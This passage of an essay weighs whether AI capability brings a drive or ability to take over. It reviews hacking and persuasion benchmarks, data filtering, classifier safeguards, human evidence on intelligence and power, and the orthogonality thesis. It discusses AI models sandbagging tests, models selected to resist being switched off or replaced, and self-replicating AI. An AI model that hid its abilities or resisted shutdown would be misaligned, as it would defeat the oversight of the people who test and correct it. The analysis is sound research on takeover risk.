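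A further step is to turn a flaw into an *exploit*, a working program that uses the flaw to take control. The model was far better at this than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues tested both models on flaws in the Firefox web browser. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two benchmarks that academic researchers built soon afterwards. ExploitGym contains 898 known flaws in widely used software, and ExploitBench contains 41 in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The British government's AI Security Institute tested both models on a simulated company network (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). A full takeover of the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

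| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: successes out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: full control, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| Simulated company network: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

The last row shows a much smaller improvement than the others. It counts steps, whereas the rest count only complete successes. Suppose an exploit works only if ten steps in a row succeed. A model that manages each step 60% of the time completes the exploit in about 0.6% of attempts, while one that manages each step 90% of the time completes it in about 35%. So a fairly ordinary improvement in general skill can produce a sudden leap in what a model can complete. Developers who tracked only complete successes would see almost no progress until shortly before the leap.

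Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and compared Anthropic's Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

These figures mostly concern writing exploits. It is less clear whether the model was also much better than earlier ones at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose sharply after its release, but spending on the search did too, since Anthropic had offered up to \$100 million in free use. In curl, a heavily audited program that earlier AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

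Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so we have only Anthropic's word that the skill was a by-product. Even if Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to hack, it may have trained it on a great deal of code in which programmers find and repair security holes. Still, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports large gains on many benchmarks, as one would expect if the hacking skill came from a general improvement. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the model's release to selected organisations, also attributes the hacking to coding and reasoning, and reports the highest scores yet on several ordinary programming tests.

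Hacking is on Bostrom's list of takeover skills, so here general usefulness does seem to have brought a dangerous ability with it. But the AI Security Institute notes that its simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it concludes only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. The tests also measured only ability, because the testers told the model to attack. Anthropic separately assessed how the model behaved when nobody had told it to attack.

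### Persuasion

Hacking is unusually close to work that companies sell. Political persuasion is less close, and some evidence suggests that it depends more on training aimed at it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with a political statement on one of 707 topics. They then discussed it for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds, and rated it again. The study measured the effect by comparing them with a group that had no such conversation.

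Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing in pre-training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with different later training, which the researchers believed to be the same size, were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers then trained for persuasion directly. They used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies, and the second model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, free model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Persuasive skill is therefore easy to add to a weak model, which makes it less likely that only a few large companies will have it.

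Persuasion may still be connected to general ability. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o came from OpenAI's own training, and nobody outside the company knows whether any of that training was meant to make the model persuasive. The difference could be a by-product, like the hacking ability of Anthropic's model. When the researchers applied their method to the big companies' models, it added only about 0.6 points on average, possibly because those models' ordinary training had already supplied most of what the method could teach.

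The way the models persuaded people also points towards general ability. Telling them to present facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or appeals to moral values, and better than simply telling them to be persuasive (10.6 points against 8.3). The more checkable claims a model made, the more it tended to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Making many relevant claims takes broad knowledge and quick recall, which a model also needs to be a good research assistant. However, when the later version of GPT-4o was told to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

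Results from newer models support both readings. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), 19,145 people took part in experiments with seven models from four companies. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A conversation with a model raised support by about 20 percentage points on average, and a real campaign video raised it by about 14. The conversation may have had an unfair advantage, since the video lasted a minute at most. An earlier experiment with an older model had found no difference in persuasiveness between AI and campaign videos, and Chen and colleagues conclude that general improvements in AI had made models more persuasive.

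Yet the models' ranking by persuasiveness does not match their general ability very well. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least, although its maker, xAI, had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a broad test of expert knowledge.

These experiments show that persuasiveness can be raised separately, but none of them shows a highly capable model that lacks it. Every model from the big companies was persuasive to some degree. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a leading model was more persuasive than experts who had prepared and had an incentive to win.

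Changing people's survey answers is still a long way from Bostrom's social manipulation. People lose nothing by moving ten points on a survey. The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up a month later, between 36 and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Persuading an official to hand over a password, or a general to ignore an order, would mean overcoming their training, their colleagues and their fear of punishment.

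### Uneven profiles

A strong common factor doesn't mean that any one model is equally good at everything. If the pupils in a class rank in the same order in mathematics and French, the correlation between their ranks is perfect, even if they all get nearly full marks in mathematics and fail French. Similarly, models could rank in the same order on every benchmark and still all share the same weakness.

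AI models do have weaknesses of this kind. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). That month Kelly and colleagues (2026), at Google, published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. The average fell to 86% when models had to answer a question correctly every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions, to pass it.

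Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. The exam probably makes the worst look worse than it is in everyday use, since the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. But models can be unreliable at harder work too. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the attack on the AI Security Institute's simulated network in three of its ten attempts, so it was capable of every step, but it failed to finish the attack in the other seven.

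Problems with seeing accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. Haznitrama and colleagues found the same weakness in models from 2025, using a game in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should not reopen an empty one. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with pictures alone and 0.99 with pictures plus a written description that contained no new information. People mostly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened, whereas the models failed to use the full list of moves they were given.

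Current AI has the kinds of skill gaps that sceptics of takeover describe, but these may offer little protection because a takeover may not depend much on the missing skills. A system that worked through code, email and bank transfers would rarely need to interpret a picture. Its unreliability would be a bigger obstacle, at least in a plan where one mistake could expose the system.

### Taking a skill out

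The most direct way to test whether a dangerous skill can be separated from useful ones is to try to remove it. Developers can do this by deleting relevant material from the data before training.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained fairly small language models, with 6.9 billion adjustable weights each, from scratch on data from which they had filtered out biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker might, by training the models further on texts about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words), which was more than ten times better than earlier methods that tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

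This is the clearest case of a dangerous ability being separated from useful ones. But when the researchers supplied the missing information in the model's instructions, as a search engine might, the model could use it. The filter had removed facts but not the ability to reason with them. Removing the facts may be enough where they are hard to find. However, a much more capable model might work out some of them from ordinary biology, and an experiment on small models can't rule that out.

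Hacking has turned out to be harder to remove. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3.1 Pro, having taken material about cyberattacks out of its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The company's previous model had scored 33%. Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over the old one. With it, the gain was 48 points, and

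$$\frac{81-33}{90.5-33} = \frac{48}{57.5} \approx 0.83,$$

so about five-sixths of the improvement remained.

That fraction slightly understates what the removal achieved, because points near the top of a test are harder to gain. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If ability is measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, as in the standard model of test performance, about 73% of the improvement remained. By either measure, most of the gain in hacking came from something other than the material Moonshot removed. The most likely source is the model's general skill with code, though the filter may also have missed some material on attacks.

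The contrast with biology makes sense because making a pathogen more dangerous depends partly on particular facts, and a model that wasn't trained on them is at a disadvantage however well it reasons. Hacking requires some special techniques, but the flaw is in the code, and a model that is good enough at analyzing code can find it. Moonshot would have had to make its model worse at programming to remove that ability, and programmers are among its main customers.

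### Blocking a skill that remains

A company can also leave the skill in place and try to stop people from using it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology. Organisations that work in computer security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. A scheme that Anthropic expanded in October 2026 offers security professionals three levels of access with fewer of these blocks.

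Customers with a legitimate need for the dangerous skills can therefore have them, while the public gets a model that won't use them. The same model can also keep improving at ordinary programming. But Fable has the same ability to hack as Mythos, so the protection depends on how well the blocks work. In the joint documentation for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes breaking the security safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

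Blocking also requires the company to keep control of the model, since someone who stole the weights could run it without the classifiers. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights public in November 2026, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so it could not have relied on blocking. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model with no outside checks and train it further, including on the material that Moonshot removed.

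## Intelligence, power and the wish to dominate in humans

People on both sides of the argument about AI takeover use humans as evidence. Humans are the most intelligent animals and dominate the planet, which suggests to some that a more intelligent machine would dominate humans. Others point out that many brilliant people have no interest in ruling others.

Intelligence might help people gain power, and it might make them want power, but either could be true without the other. For example, intelligence may help a politician rise quickly, while an equally intelligent botanist never seeks power. Only a link between intelligence and wanting power would suggest that making an AI more capable also makes it more inclined to dominate.

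### The argument from evolution

LeCun and Zador based their 2019 Scientific American essay on an argument about where the wish to dominate comes from:

1. The drive to dominate evolved in humans and some other social animals because it helped them to survive and reproduce.
2. Intelligence supplies the means of reaching goals, but not the goals.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
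4. An AI system will therefore lack the drive to dominate unless somebody builds it in.

They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. They think people overlook this distinction because intelligence and dominance went together among our primate ancestors, who could rise in the group by being clever.

LeCun and Zador take their evidence from two other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males only occasionally fight over females. LeCun and Zador conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

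The difference between male and female elephants is the better evidence, since the two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent. Orangutans are a less clear case. Researchers who rate apes' personalities find that orangutans differ from one another in dominance, although the trait is less prominent in them than in chimpanzees or gorillas.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument about people, which the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in an essay for Human Progress. Pinker says no law turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors", and jokes that women are an advanced form of intelligence without that defect. But men kept women out of armies and off most thrones, so the record of conquest is a poor measure of what women wanted. Boudry adds that women still protect their own lives and resist anyone who tries to change their goals. An AI with no wish to conquer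 anything might likewise be hard to switch off.

The argument's last step also assumes that a system could come to seek dominance only through natural selection or because somebody designed it to. But a language model learns from the writing of humans, who did evolve the drive, and might pick it up from them. A system might also seek control because it helps achieve another goal.

### The replies of 2019

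In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell used the example of a coffee-fetching robot to argue that a machine could seek control as a means to another goal. LeCun answered that a goal adopted as a means to another is a much weaker motive than a built-in drive. He asked why, if this were not so, orangutans don't dominate one another.

Orangutans may have little wish to dominate each other because they live and feed alone, so control over others would gain them little. If so, they show that dominance doesn't always help an animal reach its other goals, but not that the motive to seek dominance is weak when it does help.

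When animals do fight for rank, it usually brings them something else, such as food or mates. This doesn't quite make dominance a means in the sense that matters for AI, which is that the agent seeks it in order to get something else. Fighting helps a male elephant leave offspring, but he probably isn't thinking about offspring when he fights, and evolution may simply have made him want to win. Human examples show dominance as a means more clearly. A chief executive may buy up a competitor to keep a promise to shareholders. Someone who only wants a clean kitchen may poison the ants in it, and has nearly complete power over them.

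LeCun and Russell then argued about human institutions. LeCun said that humanity has thousands of years of practice at correcting bad aims, through education for children and laws for adults and companies. He said machines should be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly. He compared leaving out the safeguards to building a car without brakes.

Russell replied that people give powerful systems the wrong objective all the time. Facebook, for example, had chosen what to show its users by maximising clicks, and later stopped. LeCun, who worked there, found this unremarkable because the company had dealt with the problem once it appeared. Russell's other example was the fossil-fuel industry. People designed oil companies to make a profit, not to endanger humanity, yet by his account the companies foresaw global warming five decades earlier and ran a campaign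 that "outwitted the rest of the human race".

Companies are a useful test of the argument from evolution because they have no testosterone or primate ancestors. If a company still seeks political influence, an objective such as profit may be enough to produce that behavior. But companies consist of people, who bring their own ambitions to work, so the example cannot show that a system whose parts have no evolved drives would behave the same way.

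Zador thought that killing humans would be a bad plan for any robot that was not all-powerful, because humans would retaliate. He suspected that people think of it first because it is one of humans' default solutions. Bengio was more concerned about the scale of harm. He said that a bad law or a badly chosen aim did limited, local damage while the only agents were weak humans. More powerful agents can exploit gaps in the rules more easily, and their mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react. He suggested that no person, company or AI should have too much power.

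Towards the end, LeCun listed points on which he thought they might agree. One was that nobody can predict all the effects of a set of incentives, so people must be able to update the objectives they give to machines. They still disagreed about the risk that somebody would accidentally build a powerful system with bad objectives that could not be changed.

### Does intelligence bring people power?

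The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. By that definition, he says, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Defining intelligence this way also makes the claim that intelligence brings power true by definition, so we can't use it to judge whether a brilliant physicist could run a country.

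If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel guesses that extreme power may correlate even more weakly with intelligence than with height. He thinks power depends mainly on having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority.

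Psychologists have measured part of this. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 independent samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between the two. It rose to 0.27 once they allowed for range restriction, which arises when the people in a study differ less in intelligence than people in general do. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of $r$ means that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the one who scores higher on leadership with probability

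$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

For a correlation of 0.27 this is about 59%, where a coin toss would give 50%.

Judge and colleagues also found that leadership correlated more strongly with how intelligent people seemed to others than with their scores on intelligence tests. Seeming intelligent may help someone become a leader, or people may assume that their leaders are intelligent. Leadership is also only loosely related to power, since someone can lead a project team well and have no influence outside it.

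Better evidence about power comes from Sweden. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) collected records on more than 200,000 people who stood for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010, of whom about 50,000 won a seat. For men born from 1951 to 1980, they added the results of tests that the army gave to about 90% of each year's 18- and 19-year-olds. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the cognitive test, and members of parliament 0.84. If scores follow a bell curve, the average mayor would score higher than about 75% of men, and the average member of parliament higher than about 80%.

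Family background explains only part of this. When Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their siblings, the gap in cognitive scores was still 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the whole population.

Much of the advantage in ability appears after people have decided to stand for office. The researchers estimated earning power by comparing people's income with that of others of similar age, education and occupation, which let them include women. On this measure, candidates who failed to win a seat were 0.19 standard deviations above average, elected councillors 0.58, mayors about 1 and members of parliament 1.4. Cognitive scores rose in the same order. All of these people had sought office, so ability seems to affect who succeeds more than who tries. However, the more able candidates may also have been more ambitious and worked harder for promotion.

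However, doctors rather than politicians had the highest cognitive scores of the professions in the study. Academic economists and political scientists came next, but their leadership scores, which an army psychologist assigned after an interview, were among the lowest. Mayors were about 0.7 standard deviations above average in leadership, and about as far above average in the cognitive test. The two scores are not independent, because the psychologist saw each man's test result before the interview and interviewed only those who had scored at least 5 out of 9.

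LeCun and Zador remark that those who seek positions of power are "rarely the smartest among us". This would be true of those who gained power even if intelligence helped a great deal, because very intelligent people are rare. The army gives its top cognitive score to 4% of men. If each of them were five times as likely as any other man to enter parliament, their share of its male members would be

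$$\frac{5 \times 0.04}{5 \times 0.04 + 0.96} \approx 17\%.$$

So Patel is right that the cleverest people don't run the world, but intelligence can still be a considerable advantage. The Swedish figures suggest that it is, at least in a stable democracy where parties and voters choose the leaders. We can learn little from these figures about how someone like Stalin rises to power.

Patel concludes that AI systems are not becoming much better at gaining power as companies train them for jobs such as coding. He does not claim this must stay true, and he accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. If power rests on authority and trust, an AI that is not a brilliant schemer could still become powerful, because people might give it authority.

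Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain built an empire partly because it had many people like him. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ correlates only modestly with individual income but strongly with the success of nations. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because estimates of national IQ are often unreliable and rich countries have better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete human ones through ordinary commerce, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink everyone.

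A reader who replied to Patel used the same observation to reach a more worrying conclusion, close to Karnofsky's. People need leaders partly because they have different abilities and aims, whereas thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could each understand physics like a physicist and people like a politician. Even perfect agreement among the copies would not by itself make anyone else trust them, however. Human studies can't test the reader's argument, because no human group consists of thousands of copies of one person.

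### Do more intelligent people want power more?

There is less evidence about wanting power. Psychologists study the need for power, but few seem to have compared it directly with intelligence. Research on personality comes closest. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, Stanek and Ones (2023) combined many earlier studies, dated between 1925 and 2013 in their *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database*. The table gives the correlations they found between personality traits and general mental ability, corrected for the unreliability of the tests. The trait descriptions follow their *Personality Construct Definitions* (2023).

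| Trait | What high scorers are like | Correlation with general mental ability | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Forceful, self-assured, prefer to lead | 0.11 | 418,630 |
| Ambition | Strong-willed, competitive, take the initiative | 0.06 | 46,473 |
| Narcissism | Self-admiring, entitled | 0.03 | 8,609 |
| Machiavellianism | Ignore right and wrong, deceive for personal gain | 0.01 | 3,247 |
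| Grandiosity and intimidation | Feel superior, look down on others | −0.11 | 4,245 |
| Interest in ideas | Enjoy exploring and combining information | 0.40 | 27,990 |

By the same formula as before, a correlation of 0.11 means that the more intelligent of two people is also the more dominant about 53.5% of the time. More than four-fifths of the people in the data for that correlation came from a single American study, Project Talent. *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023) left that study out and found almost the same correlation, 0.10. Intelligence correlates far more strongly with an interest in ideas than with any of the traits related to power.

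The result for Machiavellianism depends on the type of intelligence test. Stanek and Ones report a correlation of 0.13 between Machiavellianism and scores on tests of inductive reasoning, which ask people to work out a rule from examples. That correlation is still small, and it comes from only four samples, with 72,153 people in total. The correlation between dominance and inductive reasoning fell to 0.03.

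These scales measure how people behave among colleagues and friends. Someone who likes to chair meetings scores high on dominance but may have no wish to rule a country. A person who strongly wants power might also hide it on a questionnaire, and intelligent people might hide it better. Still, if intelligence reliably produced a wish to dominate, some sign of it should appear among hundreds of thousands of people, and there is very little.

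### Natural selection or domestication

The argument from evolution also assumes that natural selection played no part in making AI systems. According to Boudry's essay for Human Progress, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks disputes this because he thinks competition between developers is already exposing AI systems to natural selection. Selection requires only that variants pass on their features and leave different numbers of descendants. Companies make many versions of their models, build new ones using what worked in old ones, and drop those that fail. If models that made themselves hard to replace left more successors, that tendency could spread even if nobody wanted it.

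Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied in a joint paper that AI development is much more like animal domestication. People decide which systems get to "reproduce", and they choose cooperative, friendly and obedient ones. Boudry notes that chatbots can even be obsequious as a result.

Boudry and Pinker both accept that AI systems might become ruthless if they had to compete with one another without human supervision. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has imagined such a contest in a fenced-off factory, where millions of robots fight for control and the winners get to reproduce. Nobody is likely to set that up by mistake. Boudry thinks it is more likely that AI systems would accidentally go feral, copying themselves without any human choosing which ones get copied. After enough rounds of selection, the survivors would resist attempts to switch them off. He thinks governments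 should probably ban self-replicating AI for this reason.

Domestication seems the better description of how companies choose their models today, because people decide which ones to release. But breeders can select only for what they observe. A farmer who keeps the dogs that behave well in the yard may end up with dogs that chase sheep when nobody is watching, and a developer who chooses models by their test results could make the same mistake. People have also bred dogs to guard and fight rather than to be gentle, and an army might want something similar from an AI.

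Competition also affects the breeders, which here are AI companies. If customers prefer an assistant that gets things done without asking permission, a company that sells a more cautious one will lose business. Its models will then have fewer successors, even though people made every decision. So Hendrycks's concern could be partly right even if Boudry and Friederich have the better analogy.

### From people to machines

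One brilliant person with no wish to rule anyone is enough to refute the claim that high intelligence always brings a wish to dominate. Humans have a long history of competing for rank, so it would be strange if intelligence and that wish could separate in a human brain but never in a machine.

We can't use the human evidence to predict how often the ability to dominate and the goal of dominating will occur separately in AI systems. A correlation among people can't reveal anything about traits that everyone shares. Every intelligent person has a heart, for example, but having one doesn't correlate with intelligence because everyone else has one too. If everybody has at least some desire for status, the personality studies show only that more intelligent people don't have much more of it than others. The studies also cover only the range of human intelligence, and an AI might be far outside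 it.

The more basic problem with generalizing from humans to AI is that all humans share an evolutionary history, so a study of a million people is in one respect a study of a single case. Each AI system gets its tendencies from what its developers trained it on and rewarded. Two companies could build equally capable systems, one that seeks control over people and one that doesn't, and we couldn't tell which was which by studying humans.

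## Whether ability settles which goals a system has, or whether it has any

Humans are a small and closely related sample of the minds that could exist. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us but had nearly identical brains. An intelligent alien would probably care about things like food and injury because it would have evolved, but an AI need not care about either.

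### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes on a graph of possible agents. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could be superb at all of these and have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

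The word "nearly" allows for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself would not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis has roots in David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Believing that it is raining makes people take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Hume called reason the slave of the passions, and wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. If he was right, an AI could learn everything there is to know without gaining a new final goal, because learning would only give it more beliefs.

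Many philosophers disagree with Hume and think that anyone who really understands that an act is cruel has some motive not to do it. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could still hold if they are right, because an AI might have another desire strong enough to override that motive, or might become very intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that produce it.

Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. But the man could be excellent at getting all his dental appointments moved to Tuesdays, and by intelligence Bostrom means only that kind of skill.

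### Possible, easy and likely

People use the orthogonality thesis to support claims of very different strength.

| Claim | What it means | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | A highly capable system could have nearly any final goal | Well |
| Equally easy | Developers could build in any of those goals with about the same effort | Poorly |
| Equally likely | Training is as likely to produce one of those goals as another | Hardly at all |

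*Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses a story to illustrate how a highly capable system could have almost any goal. Suppose an alien credibly offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people made. People could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same engineering problem and could solve it the same way. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues more formally that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as mathematical idealisations and as physically possible machines.

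Arbital also states a strong form of the thesis, on which an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal. This may be true of agents that already exist, but instilling a goal can be hard even when pursuing it is easy. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand than one with human-like values. He also notes that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice. The order of difficulty may differ for language models, since they learn from human writing, which contains far more about love and fairness than about counting sand.

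*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the modest claim about possibility and then reason as if intelligence and motivation were almost unrelated in practice. A similar mistake is to assume that an AI will probably have bad goals because most possible goals are bad. *The problem* (2025), an introduction to extinction risk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us. That may be so, but developers don't choose goals at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet most books are not, because authors choose their letters deliberately. MIRI's forecast depends on its separate reasons, to do with how training works, for expecting bad goals.

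The well-supported claim therefore gives no reason to think a goal of domination is likely or unlikely. A system able to rule the world could want to rule it, or could want only to fill in tax returns correctly. Its ability alone does not show that it must want power, or that it is too intelligent to want it.

### Separating the planner from the goal

In some existing programs, the goal can be changed without changing the skill. A route-finder searches the map in the same way whatever destination the driver types in. If someone reverses the scores in a chess program that searches for the moves leading to the highest score, it will search for losing moves instead.

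Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe this split mathematically. A *reward function* $R$ gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent is after. A *policy* $\pi$ lists what the agent actually does in each situation. A *planner* $p$ turns the one into the other:

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

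The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and blind spots. In these terms, the orthogonality thesis is the claim that a good planner can take nearly any reward function as input.

The difficulty is in inferring a system's goal from its behaviour. Suppose an AI keeps its access to a company's server while its task is running and gives up that access when the task is finished. One reward function that fits this behaviour is $R$ in the table below, and $-R$ is the opposite of $R$.

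| Situation | Action | Score under $R$ | Score under $-R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task running | Keep access | 1 | −1 |
| Task running | Give up access | 0 | 0 |
| Task finished | Keep access | 0 | 0 |
| Task finished | Give up access | 1 | −1 |

A planner that always picks the action scoring highest on the reward function $R$ keeps access during the task and gives it up afterwards. A planner that always picks the action scoring lowest on $-R$ does the same. So this behavior could come from an AI that wants to behave properly and is good at getting what it wants, one that wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it, or one that has no goal and follows a fixed rule. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any policy is compatible with any reward function, because there is always some planner that produces that policy from that reward function.

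More observation would not help, since the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this sort of problem, fails too. Turning a sensible planner and goal into their opposites takes only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The fixed rule is probably simpler than either, because it contains only the behaviour, whereas a realistic account of a person, with all their biases, has to contain more.

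Nobody seriously expects a perfectly perverse AI, but the same ambiguity arises in ordinary testing. A model that does badly on a hacking test may be bad at hacking, or it may be good at hacking and failing on purpose.

People routinely infer one another's goals correctly because they assume that others are roughly competent and want roughly human things. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that any method of inferring goals needs some. Testers can assume that an AI is as competent in one setting as it has been in similar ones. They can also use evidence other than behaviour, such as how the developers trained it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that a long record of good behaviour can't by itself show what goals a system has, though it doesn't make those goals unknowable.

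### Would an intelligent system give up a foolish goal?

A common objection is that anything clever enough to take over the world would also see that filling it with paperclips is pointless. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, develop this objection by arguing that the usual case for AI takeover uses "intelligence" in two senses. According to the paper, people who say a superintelligence would escape human control are imagining something like a human mind with every ability greatly increased, but when they say it could have any goal, they mean only skill at achieving the goals it is given.

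Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo. In the usual story, it realises that it cannot win at Go if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it never realises that some things are more important than winning at Go. They ask why a system that can reason about things outside the game, such as its off switch, would not realise this too.

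In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, Fodor (2018) had already made a similar complaint about Bostrom's book, which he found uses "intelligence" in three senses. His table rates how plausible the steps of Bostrom's argument are under each sense. "Quick takeoff" means rapid self-improvement, and the superpowers are the six abilities, such as hacking and social manipulation, that Bostrom thinks a takeover would use.

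| Sense of intelligence | Quick takeoff | All the superpowers | Absurd goals | Goals never change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most human mental abilities | Highly unlikely | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| A single quantity, like IQ | Likely | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Skill at prediction and planning | Unclear | Highly unlikely | Likely | Likely |

No row has every step rated likely. Fodor acknowledges that the ratings are his own judgements. The most important one here is that a system with the full range of human abilities would be highly unlikely to have an absurd goal. He gives this rating because those abilities include pondering moral dilemmas and examining one's own desires.

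But understanding a moral argument is different from being moved by it. A successful con artist understands trust and guilt, and uses that understanding to rob people. An AI could likewise have the ability to write an excellent essay on why killing is wrong without the essay affecting its goals. A reader who replied to Fodor pointed out that some famous intellectuals combined a deep grasp of literature and a talent for moral philosophy with terrible aims. So the case for takeover can use the broad sense of intelligence throughout, but it then needs an argument that a broadly intelligent system could keep a bad goal, because this no longer follows from the definition.

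Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, tries to supply that argument. An AI that wants paperclips, and wonders whether it should want to preserve ecosystems instead, can only judge the two goals by the one it has now, so it asks which would lead to more paperclips. The answer is usually to keep wanting paperclips. Häggström says that if the AI did switch because ecosystems were worthier, paperclips were never its final goal.

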